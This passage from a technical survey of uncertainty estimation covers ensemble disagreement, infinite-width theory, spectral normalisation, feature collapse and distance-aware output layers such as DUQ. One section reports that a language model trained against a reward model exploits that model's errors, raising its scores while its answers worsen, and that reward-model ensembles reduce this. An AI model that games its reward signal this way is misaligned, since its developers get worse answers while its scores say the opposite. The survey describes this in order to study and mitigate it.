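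On MNIST, mutual information fell about fourfold when networks were made 128 times as wide, and it changed little beyond a width of 32×. The simplest version of the averaging explanation, in which the wider network averages 128 times as many independent parts, predicts a fall of about 128-fold. The parts may be strongly correlated, or the shrinkage may have another cause.

To test the hypothesis, Kirsch tried to extract an ensemble from one MNIST network of width 64×. He trained ten masks, each of which keeps some rows and columns of every weight matrix and removes the rest. He trained them to differ from one another while still classifying the training images well. The ten sub-networks had nearly as much mutual information as ten separately trained networks of the same width. But the entropy of their averaged prediction was worse at detecting Fashion-MNIST than the entropy of the original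 network's prediction.

This result is limited support for implicit ensembling. The training rewarded differences between masks, so the result shows that varied sub-networks can be found in a wide network, but not that the network normally averages them. Separately trained networks of that width also disagree much less than narrow ones, so matching their level of disagreement doesn't recover the disagreement lost with width.

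For image classifiers pretrained on ImageNet, Kirsch used a simpler method. These networks average their features over the whole image just before the output layer. Removing that step gives a separate prediction for each tile of the image, and the disagreement between tiles can serve as an uncertainty score. He measured how closely the accuracy on accepted images followed this score. For a ResNet-152 with 49 tiles, the covariance was 0.054, compared with 0.046 for the entropy of the intact network. For a ResNeXt-101, it was 0.043 for tile disagreement and 0.046 for entropy. Calibration was worse for the ResNets, and a transformer needed a weighted version of mutual information. He calls the results mixed but promising. Tiles can also disagree simply because the object occupies only some of them.

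### What happens at infinite width

Kirsch also links the shrinkage to the theory of infinitely wide networks, and writes that in this limit all initialisations reach the same predictive function. This holds in some infinite-width limits, but not in the one he cites. For networks trained to the end on squared error with small steps, Lee, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models*, derive the final prediction as

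$$f_\infty(x)=\underbrace{\Theta(x,X)\,\Theta(X,X)^{-1}Y}_{\text{same for every seed}}+\underbrace{f_0(x)-\Theta(x,X)\,\Theta(X,X)^{-1}f_0(X)}_{\text{depends on the seed}}.$$

$X$ and $Y$ are the training inputs and labels, and $f_0$ is the function the network computes before training. The neural tangent kernel $\Theta$ measures how much a training step on one input changes the output on another. At infinite width, this kernel is the same for every seed and stays constant during training, but $f_0$ remains random. Training removes the effect of $f_0$ at the training inputs, but at other inputs it removes only as much as the kernel carries over from the training inputs.

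Suppose an ensemble trains on one input with a label of 2, and changing a member's output there changes its output at a new input by half as much. One member starts with an output of 1 at both inputs. Training raises its output by 1 at the training input and by 0.5 at the new one, where it ends at 1.5. A second member starts at 0 on the training input and −1 on the new one. Training raises these outputs by 2 and 1, so it ends at 0 on the new input. Both members fit the label perfectly, but their outputs at the new input still differ by 1.5.

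So different seeds give different trained functions, even though they share a kernel. He, Lakshminarayanan and Teh (2020), in *Bayesian Deep Ensembles via the Neural Tangent Kernel*, use the same formula and attribute the ensemble's uncertainty to the random $f_0$. Both papers add that this spread generally isn't the posterior of any Bayesian model. The exception in the usual setting is a network in which only the last layer is trained.

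Disagreement does vanish if the initial function is zero. In *Dynamics of Finite Width Kernel and Prediction Fluctuations*, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2023) study one such case by subtracting $f_0$ from the network's output throughout training. They also study the mean-field limit, which scales the output differently and lets the network keep learning features at infinite width. Suppose the output layer adds 10,000 random signals, each equal to 1 or −1. Dividing the sum by the square root of their number, 100, gives an output of typical size 1, and this size is the same at any width. Mean-field scaling divides by 10,000 instead, so the typical output is 0.01 and approaches zero as the network grows.

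| Infinite-width limit | Features | Initial function | Disagreement after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tangent kernel | Fixed | Random | Remains |
| Tangent kernel, initial function subtracted | Fixed | Zero | Vanishes |
| Mean field | Learned | Zero | Vanishes |

In the last two cases, the variance between seeds is roughly proportional to one divided by the width. Vyas, Atanasov and colleagues (2023) observed this in networks with mean-field scaling in *Feature-Learning Networks Are Consistent Across Widths At Realistic Scales*. When networks trained on each example only once or a few times, wide networks had similar loss curves and made similar predictions on individual test inputs. The width needed was about 128 channels for small photographs, about 512 for ImageNet and about 4,000 units for a language task. Output scaling can therefore affect how much ensemble members disagree in networks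 of practical size, even though it adds no information about the task.

### One large network or several small ones

If larger networks agree more, a single large one might predict as well as an ensemble of small ones. *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* (Abe, Buchanan and colleagues, 2022) compared an ensemble of four ResNet-18 networks with one wider network, WideResNet-18-4. Both had a Brier score of about 0.084 on CIFAR-10 and about 0.210 on CIFAR-10.1, a newer test set collected in the same way.

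The ensemble and the wide network also tended to improve on the same images. For each image, Abe and colleagues calculated how much better each of them did than a single ResNet-18. These improvements had a correlation of 0.81 on CIFAR-10 and 0.76 on CIFAR-10.1. Some of this correlation is automatic, because both improvements are measured against the same ResNet-18 score. The comparison with controls is more persuasive, because the improvements of the ensemble and the wide network were about as similar as those of two ensembles with matching performance.

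Abe and colleagues conclude that disagreement estimates how much a larger network would help, because disagreement equals the improvement in Brier score from averaging the members' predictions. This is compatible with part of the definition of epistemic uncertainty, which is uncertainty that a better model or more data can reduce. The finding does not establish whether disagreement also shows where more data would help.

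Abe and colleagues also found that ensembles disagreed more on shifted images than on familiar ones, but the average uncertainty of their members was higher too. Among images with the same average member uncertainty, disagreement was nearly the same for both groups. The pattern held for ten ensembles trained on CIFAR-10 and three trained on ImageNet. Disagreement therefore added little information beyond the individual networks' uncertainty, so Abe and colleagues advise caution about using ensembles to separate epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty. But most of the shifted images belonged to the same classes as the training data, so the result doesn't establish what happens with entirely new kinds of input.

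In *Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization*, Dern, Cunningham and Pleiss (2024) prove a similar equivalence for a simplified network. Its first layer computes $D$ fixed random features, and training changes only the output layer. When $D$ exceeds the number of training examples $N$, many settings of the output weights fit the data exactly, and training from zero selects the smallest. Under mild conditions, the average prediction of infinitely many such networks equals the prediction of a single infinitely wide one. The variance between members is therefore the average squared difference between a member's prediction and that of the infinitely wide network.

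If the features follow a Gaussian distribution, this variance has a simple formula:

$$\text{variance}(x)=\frac{r^2(x)\,\|h_\infty\|^2}{D-N-1}.$$

Here $\|h_\infty\|^2$ measures how complicated the infinitely wide network's function is. The term $r^2(x)$ is the posterior variance of a Gaussian process, a standard Bayesian model, and measures how poorly the training inputs determine the value at $x$. The disagreement ranks inputs in the same order as this variance, but its size also depends on the network's width. With six training points, increasing the width from 200 to 400 features changes the denominator from 193 to 393. This roughly halves the disagreement at every input, even though there is no new information about the task.

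With more realistic features, the ensemble variance and the Bayesian variance no longer agree even in ranking. In an experiment with six training points and the common ReLU activation, Dern and colleagues found that the two had substantially different shapes. They argue that one can't generally interpret an ensemble's variance as Bayesian uncertainty.

They also compared ensembles with single networks that had the same total number of parameters. The ensembles consisted of fully connected networks with layers of 256 units, trained on 12,000 examples, and their prediction error was almost the same as that of the single networks. Vyas and colleagues, by contrast, found that a single wide network beat even a large ensemble of narrow ones. Averaging removed the variation between seeds but not the bias that the narrow networks shared. The findings are compatible because the theorem by Dern and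 colleagues covers only networks whose features stay fixed, while Vyas and colleagues studied networks that learn their features.

A larger network can therefore replace an ensemble if the aim is a good prediction. But it gives only one predictive distribution, so a user who wants to separate epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty needs another way to measure the epistemic part.

### Adding disagreement back

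One way to preserve disagreement between ensemble members is to add a different fixed random function to the output of each member's trainable network. If the fixed function is 3 at a training input with a label of 5, the network learns to output 2 there. Where there are no data, the network isn't trained to compensate for the fixed function, so the members disagree.

In the tangent-kernel limit, a network's initial function varies less than a Bayesian prior with the same kernel would require. He et al. calculate the missing variance and add a random function to each ensemble member to supply it. In the infinite-width limit, the trained members are then samples from a Bayesian posterior, and the ensemble's predictions are less confident than those of an ordinary one. The method adds negligible computation and memory. A related method, randomised priors, pulls each member towards its own random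 starting function and adds noise to its labels. This gives exact posterior samples for models that are linear in their parameters. With either method, disagreement far from the data mostly reflects the designer's chosen prior.

D'Angelo and Fortuin (2021), in *Repulsive Deep Ensembles are Bayesian*, instead add a term to each training update that pushes members apart if they are too similar. In the idealised theory, the members then spread out over the posterior instead of gathering at its peaks. For example, if a coin lands heads in eight of ten tosses, ordinary members all predict an 80% chance of heads, while members trained with the extra term would settle at different values around 80%.

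A designer can also reward disagreement directly in the loss. *Pathologies of Predictive Diversity in Deep Ensembles* (2023), a later study by Abe's group, covers nearly 600 ensembles of image classifiers trained with methods that encourage or discourage disagreement. Encouraging disagreement could help ensembles of small networks but harmed ensembles of large ones. Discouraging it was often harmless for the large networks. Dern and colleagues note that training each member on a bootstrap sample, which nearly always helps ensembles of simple models, can harm deep ensembles.

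A penalty that forces ensemble members to disagree harms strong networks that are already right. Two members that both give the correct class a probability of 99% have a log loss of 0.01. If the penalty forces their probabilities 20 percentage points apart, they can do no better than 100% and 80%, which average to 90% and raise the log loss to at least 0.105. Disagreement is useful where the data leave the answer open, but a penalty on the training examples creates it where the answer is known. Adding a fixed random function to each member avoids this, because the member's trainable part can cancel the function at the training points.

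### Members with the same pretrained start

Most users of large networks start from a network pretrained on a large general dataset, rather than from random weights, and fine-tune it on a smaller dataset for their own task. If all the members of an ensemble start from the same pretrained network, they share the features it learned and may share its mistakes.

In the infinite-width formula, two members that start from the same function and have the same kernel make identical predictions, because every term is the same for both. Fine-tuning usually adds a new output layer with random weights, which gives the members different initial functions. But if two inputs have the same pretrained features, each member makes the same prediction for both, whatever its output layer, so the members disagree equally about the two inputs unless fine-tuning changes the features. The formula is only a rough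 guide to real fine-tuning, which also varies the order of the examples and may not follow the linear theory.

Reward models provided an early test of such ensembles. A reward model is a network, usually a fine-tuned language model, that scores answers by how much people would like them. Developers train another language model to produce answers with high scores. This model can exploit errors in the reward model, so its scores rise while its answers get worse.

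*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste et al., 2023) uses several reward models that start from the same pretrained network and differ in the random weights of the output layer and the order of the data. It tests two ways to penalise disagreement, which are taking the lowest score and subtracting a multiple of the variance from the average. Suppose three reward models give one answer scores of 6, 5 and 1 and give another answer 3 each time. The first answer has the higher average, at 4, but the second ranks higher by lowest score, with 3 against 1.

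A much larger reward model stood in for human judgement. When the system generated many answers and kept the highest-scoring one, the cautious rules almost eliminated the problem and improved performance by up to 70%. With reinforcement learning, the rules reduced the problem, and adding a small penalty for moving away from the original language model prevented it. Ensemble members that start from the same pretrained model can therefore disagree enough to be useful.

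*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein et al., 2023) compared reward model ensembles whose members had different pretraining seeds with ensembles whose members differed only in their fine-tuning seeds. Both did better than a single reward model, and the separately pretrained ensembles did better than those whose members shared a pretrained network. This is direct evidence that disagreement among members fine-tuned from the same network understates the uncertainty. However, pretraining every member separately takes far more compute than fine-tuning one network several times.

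Even pretraining the reward models separately did not stop the language model from exploiting their scores. In several cases, all the reward models made similar errors, so the ensemble gave bad answers high scores with little disagreement. The models had still been trained on the same human preferences. If those preferences don't penalize a flaw, training with new seeds won't expose it, and taking the lowest score doesn't help when every score is too high.

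## Keeping inputs apart in the feature extractor

Deterministic uncertainty methods can recognise an unfamiliar input without relying on disagreement between networks, but only if its features differ from those of the training examples, which ordinary training doesn't ensure.

### Why features collapse

A classifier's log loss depends on an input only through the network's predicted class probabilities. If two inputs have the same class probabilities, the feature extractor can map both to the same point without raising the loss. With two classes, a single feature, the probability of the first class, would be enough for perfect predictions. The extractor can discard everything else about an image, including whether it shows an animal. Postels, Segu and colleagues (2022) add in *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty* that discarding information can improve performance on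 the training distribution when the network exploits a spurious correlation. If most of the dogs in a dataset stand on grass, for example, the network may keep the colour of the background but not the shape of the animal.

Suppose the training data form two round clusters in a plane, one centred at (−2, 0) and the other at (2, 0). The horizontal coordinate separates them, so a network could use it as its only feature. The point (2, 50) is far from all the training data, but its feature is 2, the same as that of the second cluster's centre. No distance or density computed from the feature can distinguish the two points. Researchers call it feature collapse when a network maps clearly different inputs to nearly the same features.

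In a similar experiment, van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues trained networks on two Gaussian clusters and then computed the features of a grid of unrelated points (*On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty*, 2021). An unconstrained network mapped the plane onto a line and moved one marked point from an empty region to the middle of a class. A network with residual connections and spectral normalisation, both explained below, preserved the relative distances between points.

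Some deterministic methods replace the usual output layer with a Gaussian process, and van Amersfoort and colleagues prove that its training objective can encourage collapse directly. Once the model fits the labels, the remaining part of the loss is

$$\log\left|K+\sigma^2 I\right|,$$

where $K$ contains the similarity between the features of every pair of training inputs and $\sigma^2$ is the noise variance. For two inputs with similarity $k$ and a noise variance of 0.1, the determinant is $1.1^2-k^2$. It falls from 1.21 when the features are unrelated to 0.21 when they are identical, so training can lower the loss by pulling features together.

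### Limits on shrinking and stretching

The standard remedy is a bi-Lipschitz constraint, which limits how much the feature extractor $h$ may change the distance between any two inputs:

$$L_1\,\|x-x'\|\;\le\;\|h(x)-h(x')\|\;\le\;L_2\,\|x-x'\|, \qquad 0<L_1\le L_2.$$

The lower limit prevents feature collapse by requiring inputs that are far apart to have features some distance apart. The upper limit prevents a tiny change in the input from changing the features a lot. Without it, a little camera noise could move an ordinary test image's features far from the training features, and the method would wrongly flag the image as unfamiliar.

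Suppose $L_1=0.5$ and $L_2=2$. Two inputs 10 units apart then have features between 5 and 20 units apart, while two inputs 4 units apart have features between 2 and 8 units apart. The ranges overlap, so the closer pair of inputs can have the more distant features. The constraint guarantees that the more distant pair of inputs has the more distant features only if one input distance is more than $L_2/L_1=4$ times the other, so it is most useful when $L_1$ and $L_2$ are close together.

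### Penalising the gradient

One way to encourage both limits is a two-sided gradient penalty. DUQ, an earlier method from van Amersfoort's group, uses this approach. For an output $f$ of the network, a typical penalty is

$$\lambda\big(\|\nabla_x f(x)\|-1\big)^2,$$

where the gradient measures how fast the output changes as the input changes, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Leaving out $\lambda$, a gradient of size 3 adds 4 to the loss and a gradient of size 0.2 adds 0.64. The penalty therefore discourages both excessive and insufficient sensitivity.

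This is only a soft constraint, because the network can incur some penalty if its predictions improve enough. Even a gradient of the right size shows only that the output responds to some change in the input, not to every change. In the two-cluster example, the function that returns the horizontal coordinate has a gradient of size 1 everywhere, so it incurs no penalty even though it discards the vertical coordinate.

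Postels and colleagues point out that the penalty also adds computation, because training has to differentiate the input gradient again with respect to the weights. In the comparison by van Amersfoort and colleagues, DUQ took 3.5 times as long as a standard network. *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2020) describes a different problem, which affects layers that add a learned function to their input. Forcing the gradient to have size 1 can push that function towards zero, so that the layer just copies its input.

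### Spectral normalisation

Most later methods instead use spectral normalisation, which rescales a layer's weights so that the layer stretches distances by no more than a set factor. A weight matrix $W$ stretches vectors by different factors depending on their direction, and its spectral norm is the largest of these factors.

Researchers estimate the norm by power iteration. The algorithm multiplies a vector by $W$, multiplies the result by the transpose of $W$, and rescales it to length one. Each round turns the vector toward the direction that $W$ stretches most. For example, suppose $W$ multiplies horizontal distances by 3 and vertical distances by 0.5. Starting from (1, 1), one round gives a vector in the direction (9, 0.25), which is almost horizontal. $W$ stretches this vector by a factor of 2.999, close to the true norm of 3. Liu and colleagues found that one round per training step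 was enough. The weights change little between steps, so the algorithm can continue from its previous vector.

If the estimate $\hat\lambda$ is above the chosen limit $c$, the algorithm replaces the weights with

$$W \leftarrow \frac{c}{\hat\lambda}\,W.$$

With $c=0.9$, rescaling changes the factors of 3 and 0.5 in the example to 0.9 and 0.15. This limits stretching but not shrinking. If $W$ had multiplied the vertical coordinate by zero, rescaling would not recover it.

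The lower limit comes from residual connections. A residual block adds a learned branch $g$ to its input, so that its output is $x+g(x)$. Suppose the branch has a Lipschitz constant of $c$, which means that it stretches distances by at most that factor. The difference between two outputs is the difference between the inputs plus the difference between the branch's values. The branch can cancel at most a fraction $c$ of the input difference, so the triangle inequality gives

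$$\|x+g(x)-x'-g(x')\|\;\ge\;\|x-x'\|-\|g(x)-g(x')\|\;\ge\;(1-c)\,\|x-x'\|.$$

If the branch reinforces the difference instead, the distance grows by a factor of at most $1+c$. After $L$ blocks, the distance has changed by a factor between $(1-c)^L$ and $(1+c)^L$. The table gives these bounds for ten blocks.

| Constant of each branch | Lower limit | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.35 | 2.6 |
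| 0.5 | 0.001 | 58 |
| 0.9 | 0.0000000001 | 613 |
| 1 | 0 | 1,024 |
| 3 | 0 | about 1 million |

With a constant of 0.9, the theorem guarantees that the order of two distances is preserved only if one is about six trillion times the other. A constant of 0.1 gives much tighter limits, but each block can barely change its input. Liu and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between preserving distances and leaving the network flexible enough to learn.

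When the constant is 1, the lower limit is zero. For example, the branch $g(x)=-x$ has a constant of 1, and the block adds it to $x$, so every input maps to zero.

### The constants that researchers use

The published image classifiers use constants well above 1. Liu and colleagues set $c=6$ for a Wide ResNet when they introduced SNGP (spectral-normalised neural Gaussian process). Van Amersfoort's group set it to 3 in DUE (deterministic uncertainty estimation), as did Mukhoti and colleagues in DDU (deep deterministic uncertainty). The theorem therefore gives no lower limit for any of these networks. The constant also applies to each layer separately, and a branch usually contains two or more layers. Two convolutions with a limit of 3 can together stretch distances by a factor of 9, and two with a limit of 6 by a factor of 36.

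The researchers chose these values to protect accuracy. Liu and colleagues recommend trying several constants and keeping the smallest one that doesn't harm predictions, and van Amersfoort and colleagues did much the same. Liu and colleagues note that a constant below 1 is sufficient but not necessary for preserving distances. They also acknowledge that the looser limits for convolutions raise the question of whether some other mechanism is at work.

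The residual connection itself may keep inputs apart. A block brings two inputs much closer together only if the difference between their branch outputs points against the difference between the inputs. If these differences are perpendicular, a branch that triples the distance makes the block's outputs $\sqrt{1+9}$, or about 3.2, times as far apart as its inputs. Random directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular, so cancellation should be rare in an untrained network. Training could still produce it, since the directions in a trained branch aren't random.

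### From the theorem to a real network

Even a constant below 1 for every weight matrix would not be enough, because other operations, such as batch normalisation, can also enlarge differences between inputs. Batch normalisation divides each channel (one of the feature maps in a layer) by its standard deviation and multiplies it by a learned scale. If the standard deviation is 0.1 and the scale is 1, differences become ten times as large, so a branch whose convolution has a limit of 0.9 can have a constant of 9. In trained Wide ResNets, van Amersfoort and colleagues found that batch normalisation layers had constants of up to about 12, and that 95% of the channels had a factor above 1. SNGP normalises only the convolutions, while DUE also rescales the batch normalisation layers, which puts an upper limit on the constant of the whole network.

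Image networks also reduce the resolution several times. At these points the block can't add its input directly to the branch's output, because the sizes differ. A standard ResNet applies a small convolution to the shortcut that uses only the top-left pixel of each two-by-two patch, so only the branch can preserve information about the other three. Mukhoti and colleagues replace this convolution with average pooling, so that every pixel affects the result. They also use leaky ReLU activations, which multiply negative values by 0.01 instead of setting them to zero.

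Averaging still loses information. A patch with the values 0, 0, 1 and 1 has the same average as a patch with four values of 0.5. Van Amersfoort and colleagues name downsampling as the main reason DUE's uncertainty estimates have no guarantee. Their network turns a 32 by 32 colour image, or 3,072 numbers, into 640 features. Any continuous function that does this for all possible images must map some different images to the same features. A lower limit could still hold on a smaller set, such as realistic photographs, and Liu and colleagues define theirs on such a set.

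The norm of a convolution is also hard to compute because the convolution corresponds to a very large matrix. Layers near the end of a Wide ResNet-28-10 have 640 channels of 8 by 8 positions. The matrix for a convolution between two such layers has about 1.7 billion entries, although the convolution has only 3.7 million separate weights. DUE and DDU compute the norm exactly for convolutions that cover one position at a time, but approximate it for larger ones. The approximation never exceeds the true norm, so a layer can stretch distances by more than the chosen limit. According to Postels and colleagues, methods that compute the exact values for convolutions require too much computation to be practical.

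Reversible networks avoid some of these problems because every layer has an inverse, so the network can't discard information before the final classification. But van Amersfoort and colleagues note that they need considerably more memory and can be difficult to train. Reversibility also doesn't guarantee that inputs stay far apart. For example, a layer can shrink differences along one direction by a factor of a billion and still have an inverse, but the remaining differences are too small to be useful.

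### Distance in pixels and distance in meaning

The bi-Lipschitz constraint is limited by its measure of distance between inputs. Spectral normalisation uses Euclidean distance, the square root of the summed squared differences between pixels. If a black-and-white image of 32 by 32 pixels shows vertical stripes one pixel wide, shifting the stripes by one pixel changes all 1,024 pixels and gives the maximum distance of 32, although the picture looks the same. Adding a white 5-by-5-pixel patch to a black image gives a distance of only 5, even if the patch is a lesion on a medical scan.

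The constraint applies the same limits to meaningful and meaningless changes in the pixels, so if it preserves the difference made by the lesion, it also preserves the difference made by shifting the stripes. Liu and colleagues argue that it usually preserves meaningful distances anyway, because the upper limit makes the features less sensitive to meaningless changes and the lower limit keeps meaningful ones from being lost. This argument works only with a distance that already reflects meaning, and Postels and colleagues point out that such a distance is difficult to choose for complex data.

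Smith, van Amersfoort and colleagues (2021), in *Can Convolutional ResNets Approximately Preserve Input Distances?*, offer a more limited justification. They separate an image into low frequencies, such as broad areas of light and colour, and high frequencies, such as fine texture. They argue that the usual theory relies on conditions that don't hold in practice, but that under milder conditions spectral normalisation still gives a lower limit for differences in the low-frequency part. Such a limit would help separate a photograph of the sky from one of a forest, but it would not cover two surfaces that differ only in texture. Postels and colleagues cite this analysis to explain why the method works in convolutional residual networks.

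### What the constraint contributes in experiments

The first results for DUE don't separate the effect of spectral normalisation from that of the architecture, because the networks with and without the constraint had different designs. Van Amersfoort and colleagues trained two older methods on CIFAR-10 and used their uncertainty to detect images of house numbers from SVHN. With unconstrained VGG-19 networks, an older design without residual connections, the AUROC was 49.8% for one method and 87.6% for the other. With constrained Wide ResNets, both reached about 96%.

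Mukhoti and colleagues varied spectral normalisation within each architecture. The next table gives the AUROC of their feature density score for networks trained on CIFAR-10. CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet contain photographs of other kinds of objects and are nearer to the training data than SVHN.

| Network | Spectral normalisation | SVHN | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide ResNet-28-10 | No | 96.1% | 90.9% | 90.6% |
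| Wide ResNet-28-10 | Yes | 97.9% | 91.3% | 91.1% |
| VGG-16 | No | 89.3% | 86.6% | 86.8% |
| VGG-16 | Yes | 89.6% | 86.4% | 86.6% |

The Wide ResNet did much better than VGG-16 with or without spectral normalisation, which added at most 1.8 points. Spectral normalisation made almost no difference to VGG-16, as expected if a lower limit requires residual connections. Mukhoti and colleagues conclude that sensitivity from the residual connections matters more than smoothness from the normalisation. But the two networks differ in other ways, and the Wide ResNet also classified more accurately. Spectral normalisation had a less consistent effect after training on CIFAR-100. It raised the Wide ResNet's AUROC from 78.1% to 83.1% on Tiny ImageNet but left it at 87.5% on SVHN.

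Charpentier, Zhang and Günnemann (2023), in *Training, Architecture, and Prior for Deterministic Uncertainty Methods*, compared networks with no constraint, with residual connections alone, and with the full bi-Lipschitz constraint. They used DUE and NatPN, which estimates the density of the features. The full constraint reduced feature collapse in toy examples, but they attributed most of the reduction to the residual connections. The constraint could improve detection on simple tasks such as MNIST and CIFAR-10. It made no significant difference on CIFAR-100 or Camelyon, a dataset of tissue images.

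The constraint also made predictions worse when the test images differed from the training images but showed the same classes. In one test, networks trained on ordinary MNIST digits had to classify coloured ones. Charpentier and colleagues suggest that the constraint forces the features to include colour, which is irrelevant to the digit. A single set of features can't be fully suited to both detecting unfamiliar images and recognising digits, because an unfamiliar colour should change the features for the first task but not for the second.

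SNGP gives some evidence in the other direction. Liu and colleagues found that adding spectral normalisation to a network with a Gaussian process output layer raised accuracy on corrupted CIFAR-10 images from 71.7% to 74.6%. Corruptions such as noise and blur mostly change fine detail, so the upper limit may help with them even if the lower limit hurts on coloured digits. Detection also improved, as measured by the area under the precision–recall curve, which rose from 0.976 to 0.990 on SVHN and from 0.887 to 0.905 on CIFAR-100.

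Reconstruction, another way to preserve information, adds a decoder that rebuilds the input from the features and a loss term that penalises errors in the result. Charpentier and colleagues found that features which didn't help to distinguish the classes could still collapse completely. Reconstruction brought small improvements on coloured MNIST digits but failed on more complex data and did not improve detection. One likely reason is that the decoder trains only on familiar inputs. If the network maps a page of handwriting to the features of a cat, the decoder will return a cat, but the loss never includes that error.

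### Taking features from an earlier layer

If two inputs have identical features at one layer, they also have identical features at every later layer, but an earlier layer may still separate inputs that the last one has merged. *Probabilistic Skip Connections for Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification in Deep Neural Networks* (Jimenez and Katzfuss, 2025) uses this to add uncertainty estimates to a trained classifier without retraining it.

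They choose the layer using measures of neural collapse, a pattern that appears when training continues after the training error has stopped falling. The features of all training examples in a class converge on the class average, and the averages of different classes move as far apart as possible. The output layer then assigns an input to the class with the nearest average.

For each layer, Jimenez and Katzfuss calculate how much of the features' variance lies within classes:

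$$\text{NC1}=\frac{\text{variance within classes}}{\text{total variance}}.$$

Suppose two equally common classes have averages of −1 and 1 on a single feature. If each class has a standard deviation of 1, the variance within classes is 1 and the total variance is 2, so NC1 is 0.5. If training reduces the standard deviation to 0.3, NC1 falls to $0.09/1.09$, or about 0.08. The researchers treat values below 0.2 as a sign of collapse.

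They also measure how accurately each layer's features classify validation images when each image is assigned to the class with the nearest average. Early layers preserve more detail but usually separate the classes poorly. The method selects the most accurate layer with an NC1 above 0.2, or the layers on both sides of that cutoff if the layer's NC1 is close to it. It then compresses the selected features and fits a probabilistic model to them, such as a Gaussian process or a density. Jimenez and Katzfuss report that a VGG-16 with this addition performed as well as a ResNet-18 trained with spectral normalisation, so the method doesn't need residual connections.

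In neural collapse, the features of training examples from the same class converge. In feature collapse, the features of an unfamiliar input overlap with those of the training examples, so the input is hard to detect. The first may contribute to the second, because a network that loses the differences between cats may also lose the details that distinguish a mouse from a cat. But if the mouse's features land between the cat and dog clusters, tighter clusters make the mouse easier to detect. NC1 is measured without unfamiliar inputs, so it can suggest a suitable layer but can't show that the layer keeps those inputs apart from the training data.

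### Pretrained features

Pretraining may reduce the need for a constraint, because a network that learns a broad task has to preserve more information. Liu and colleagues tested SNGP on BERT, a language model pretrained to fill in missing words. The model had to recognise which of 150 services a user was asking for and detect requests for anything else. They left BERT's main layers unconstrained because they found that pretraining already preserved distances well and that further regularisation might harm predictions. They applied spectral normalisation, with a constant of 0.95, only to the dense layer that processes BERT's summary of the sentence.

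Normalising this one layer raised the AUROC from 94.1% to 96.9%. The layer has no residual connection, so normalisation can limit how much it stretches distances between inputs but not how much it shrinks them. The improvement therefore can't come from the residual bound, even though the constant is below 1.

Charpentier and colleagues pretrained a ResNet-50 on images and found that broad pretraining data helped more than extra training on the familiar data, CIFAR-100. DUE's average detection score over five unfamiliar datasets was 80.0% without pretraining, 81.7% after pretraining on CIFAR-100, and 90.2% after pretraining on the much larger ImageNet. NatPN's epistemic score rose from 85.8% without pretraining to 89.1% with ImageNet, but fell to 76.9% with CIFAR-100.

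Part of the gain from ImageNet pretraining may arise because the network had already seen some of the test images. STL10, one of the five unfamiliar datasets, consists of images taken from ImageNet. The pretraining comparison also didn't vary the bi-Lipschitz constraint, and a ResNet-50 already has residual connections. The comparison shows that pretraining can improve detection by more than spectral normalisation did in most of the tests above, but not whether a pretrained network would still benefit from the constraint.

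## Output layers that measure distance from the training data

Even if the feature extractor keeps unfamiliar inputs apart from the training data, an ordinary output layer does not measure the distance between them. It computes each class score as a weighted sum of the features, so its confidence depends on how far an input lies from the boundary between the classes. Take two clusters centred at (−2, 0) and (2, 0) again, and suppose that the network keeps both coordinates as features and learns log-odds of $3x_1$ for the second class. It then gives the second class a probability of 99.8% at the centre of the second cluster. The probability is also 99.8% at (2, 50) and almost exactly 100% at (50, 0), although both points are far from every training example.

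DUQ, SNGP and DUE replace this layer with one whose output depends on distance from the training data. DUQ measures the distance to one point per class, while SNGP and DUE each use a different approximation to a Gaussian process.

### DUQ: one centroid per class

In DUQ (deterministic uncertainty quantification), van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues (2020), in *Uncertainty Estimation Using a Single Deep Deterministic Neural Network*, revived the radial basis function network, a design from the 1990s that researchers had dropped because it was hard to train. Each class $c$ has a centroid $e_c$, and the class score falls as the input's features move away from it:

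$$K_c(x)=\exp\!\left(-\frac{\|W_c f(x)-e_c\|^2}{2n\sigma^2}\right).$$

Here $f(x)$ is the features, $W_c$ is a learned matrix that lets each class ignore different features, $n$ is the number of entries in the centroid vector, and the length scale $\sigma$ sets how quickly the score falls. DUQ predicts the class with the highest score and uses that score as its certainty. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (2024) subtracts that score from one to get an uncertainty.

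The table shows three inputs to a network with one feature and a length scale of 1. The cat centroid is at 0 and the dog centroid at 2.4, and the example leaves out the class matrices.

| Input | Feature | Cat score | Dog score | Certainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cat | 0.2 | 0.98 | 0.09 | 0.98 |
| Blurry animal, cat or dog | 1.2 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Page of handwriting | −1.2 | 0.49 | 0.002 | 0.49 |

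The blurry animal and the page of handwriting have the same certainty, although the first is ambiguous and the second is unfamiliar. Their dog scores differ, but the certainty is only the highest score for each input, so it doesn't reflect that difference. Van Amersfoort and colleagues interpret a position between two nearby centroids as aleatoric uncertainty and a large distance from all centroids as epistemic uncertainty, but they acknowledge that they have no formal way to separate the two.

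DUQ trains by treating each class as a separate yes-or-no question and adding up the log losses:

$$-\sum_c \big[y_c\log K_c+(1-y_c)\log(1-K_c)\big],$$

where $y_c$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. Log loss is strictly proper, so an image that is equally likely to show a cat or a dog should get about 0.5 for both. Softmax probabilities have to add up to one, but these scores don't, so an input far from every centroid can score close to zero for every class.

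Each centroid is a moving average of its class's features. With a momentum of 0.99, a batch of typical size contributes 1% to the new average. If a centroid is at 2 and the next batch averages 3, the centroid moves to 2.01. These slow updates and the yes-or-no loss made training stable enough for DUQ to match the accuracy of softmax networks. DUQ also uses the two-sided gradient penalty to counter feature collapse.

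### DUQ's results and cost

Van Amersfoort and colleagues trained DUQ on the clothing images of Fashion-MNIST and tested how well it could distinguish them from unfamiliar inputs, the MNIST digits. DUQ's AUROC was 95.5%, compared with 86.1% for an ensemble of five networks and 84.3% for a single softmax network. DUQ reached 94.8% without the gradient penalty, so nearly all of the improvement came from the output layer and its loss.

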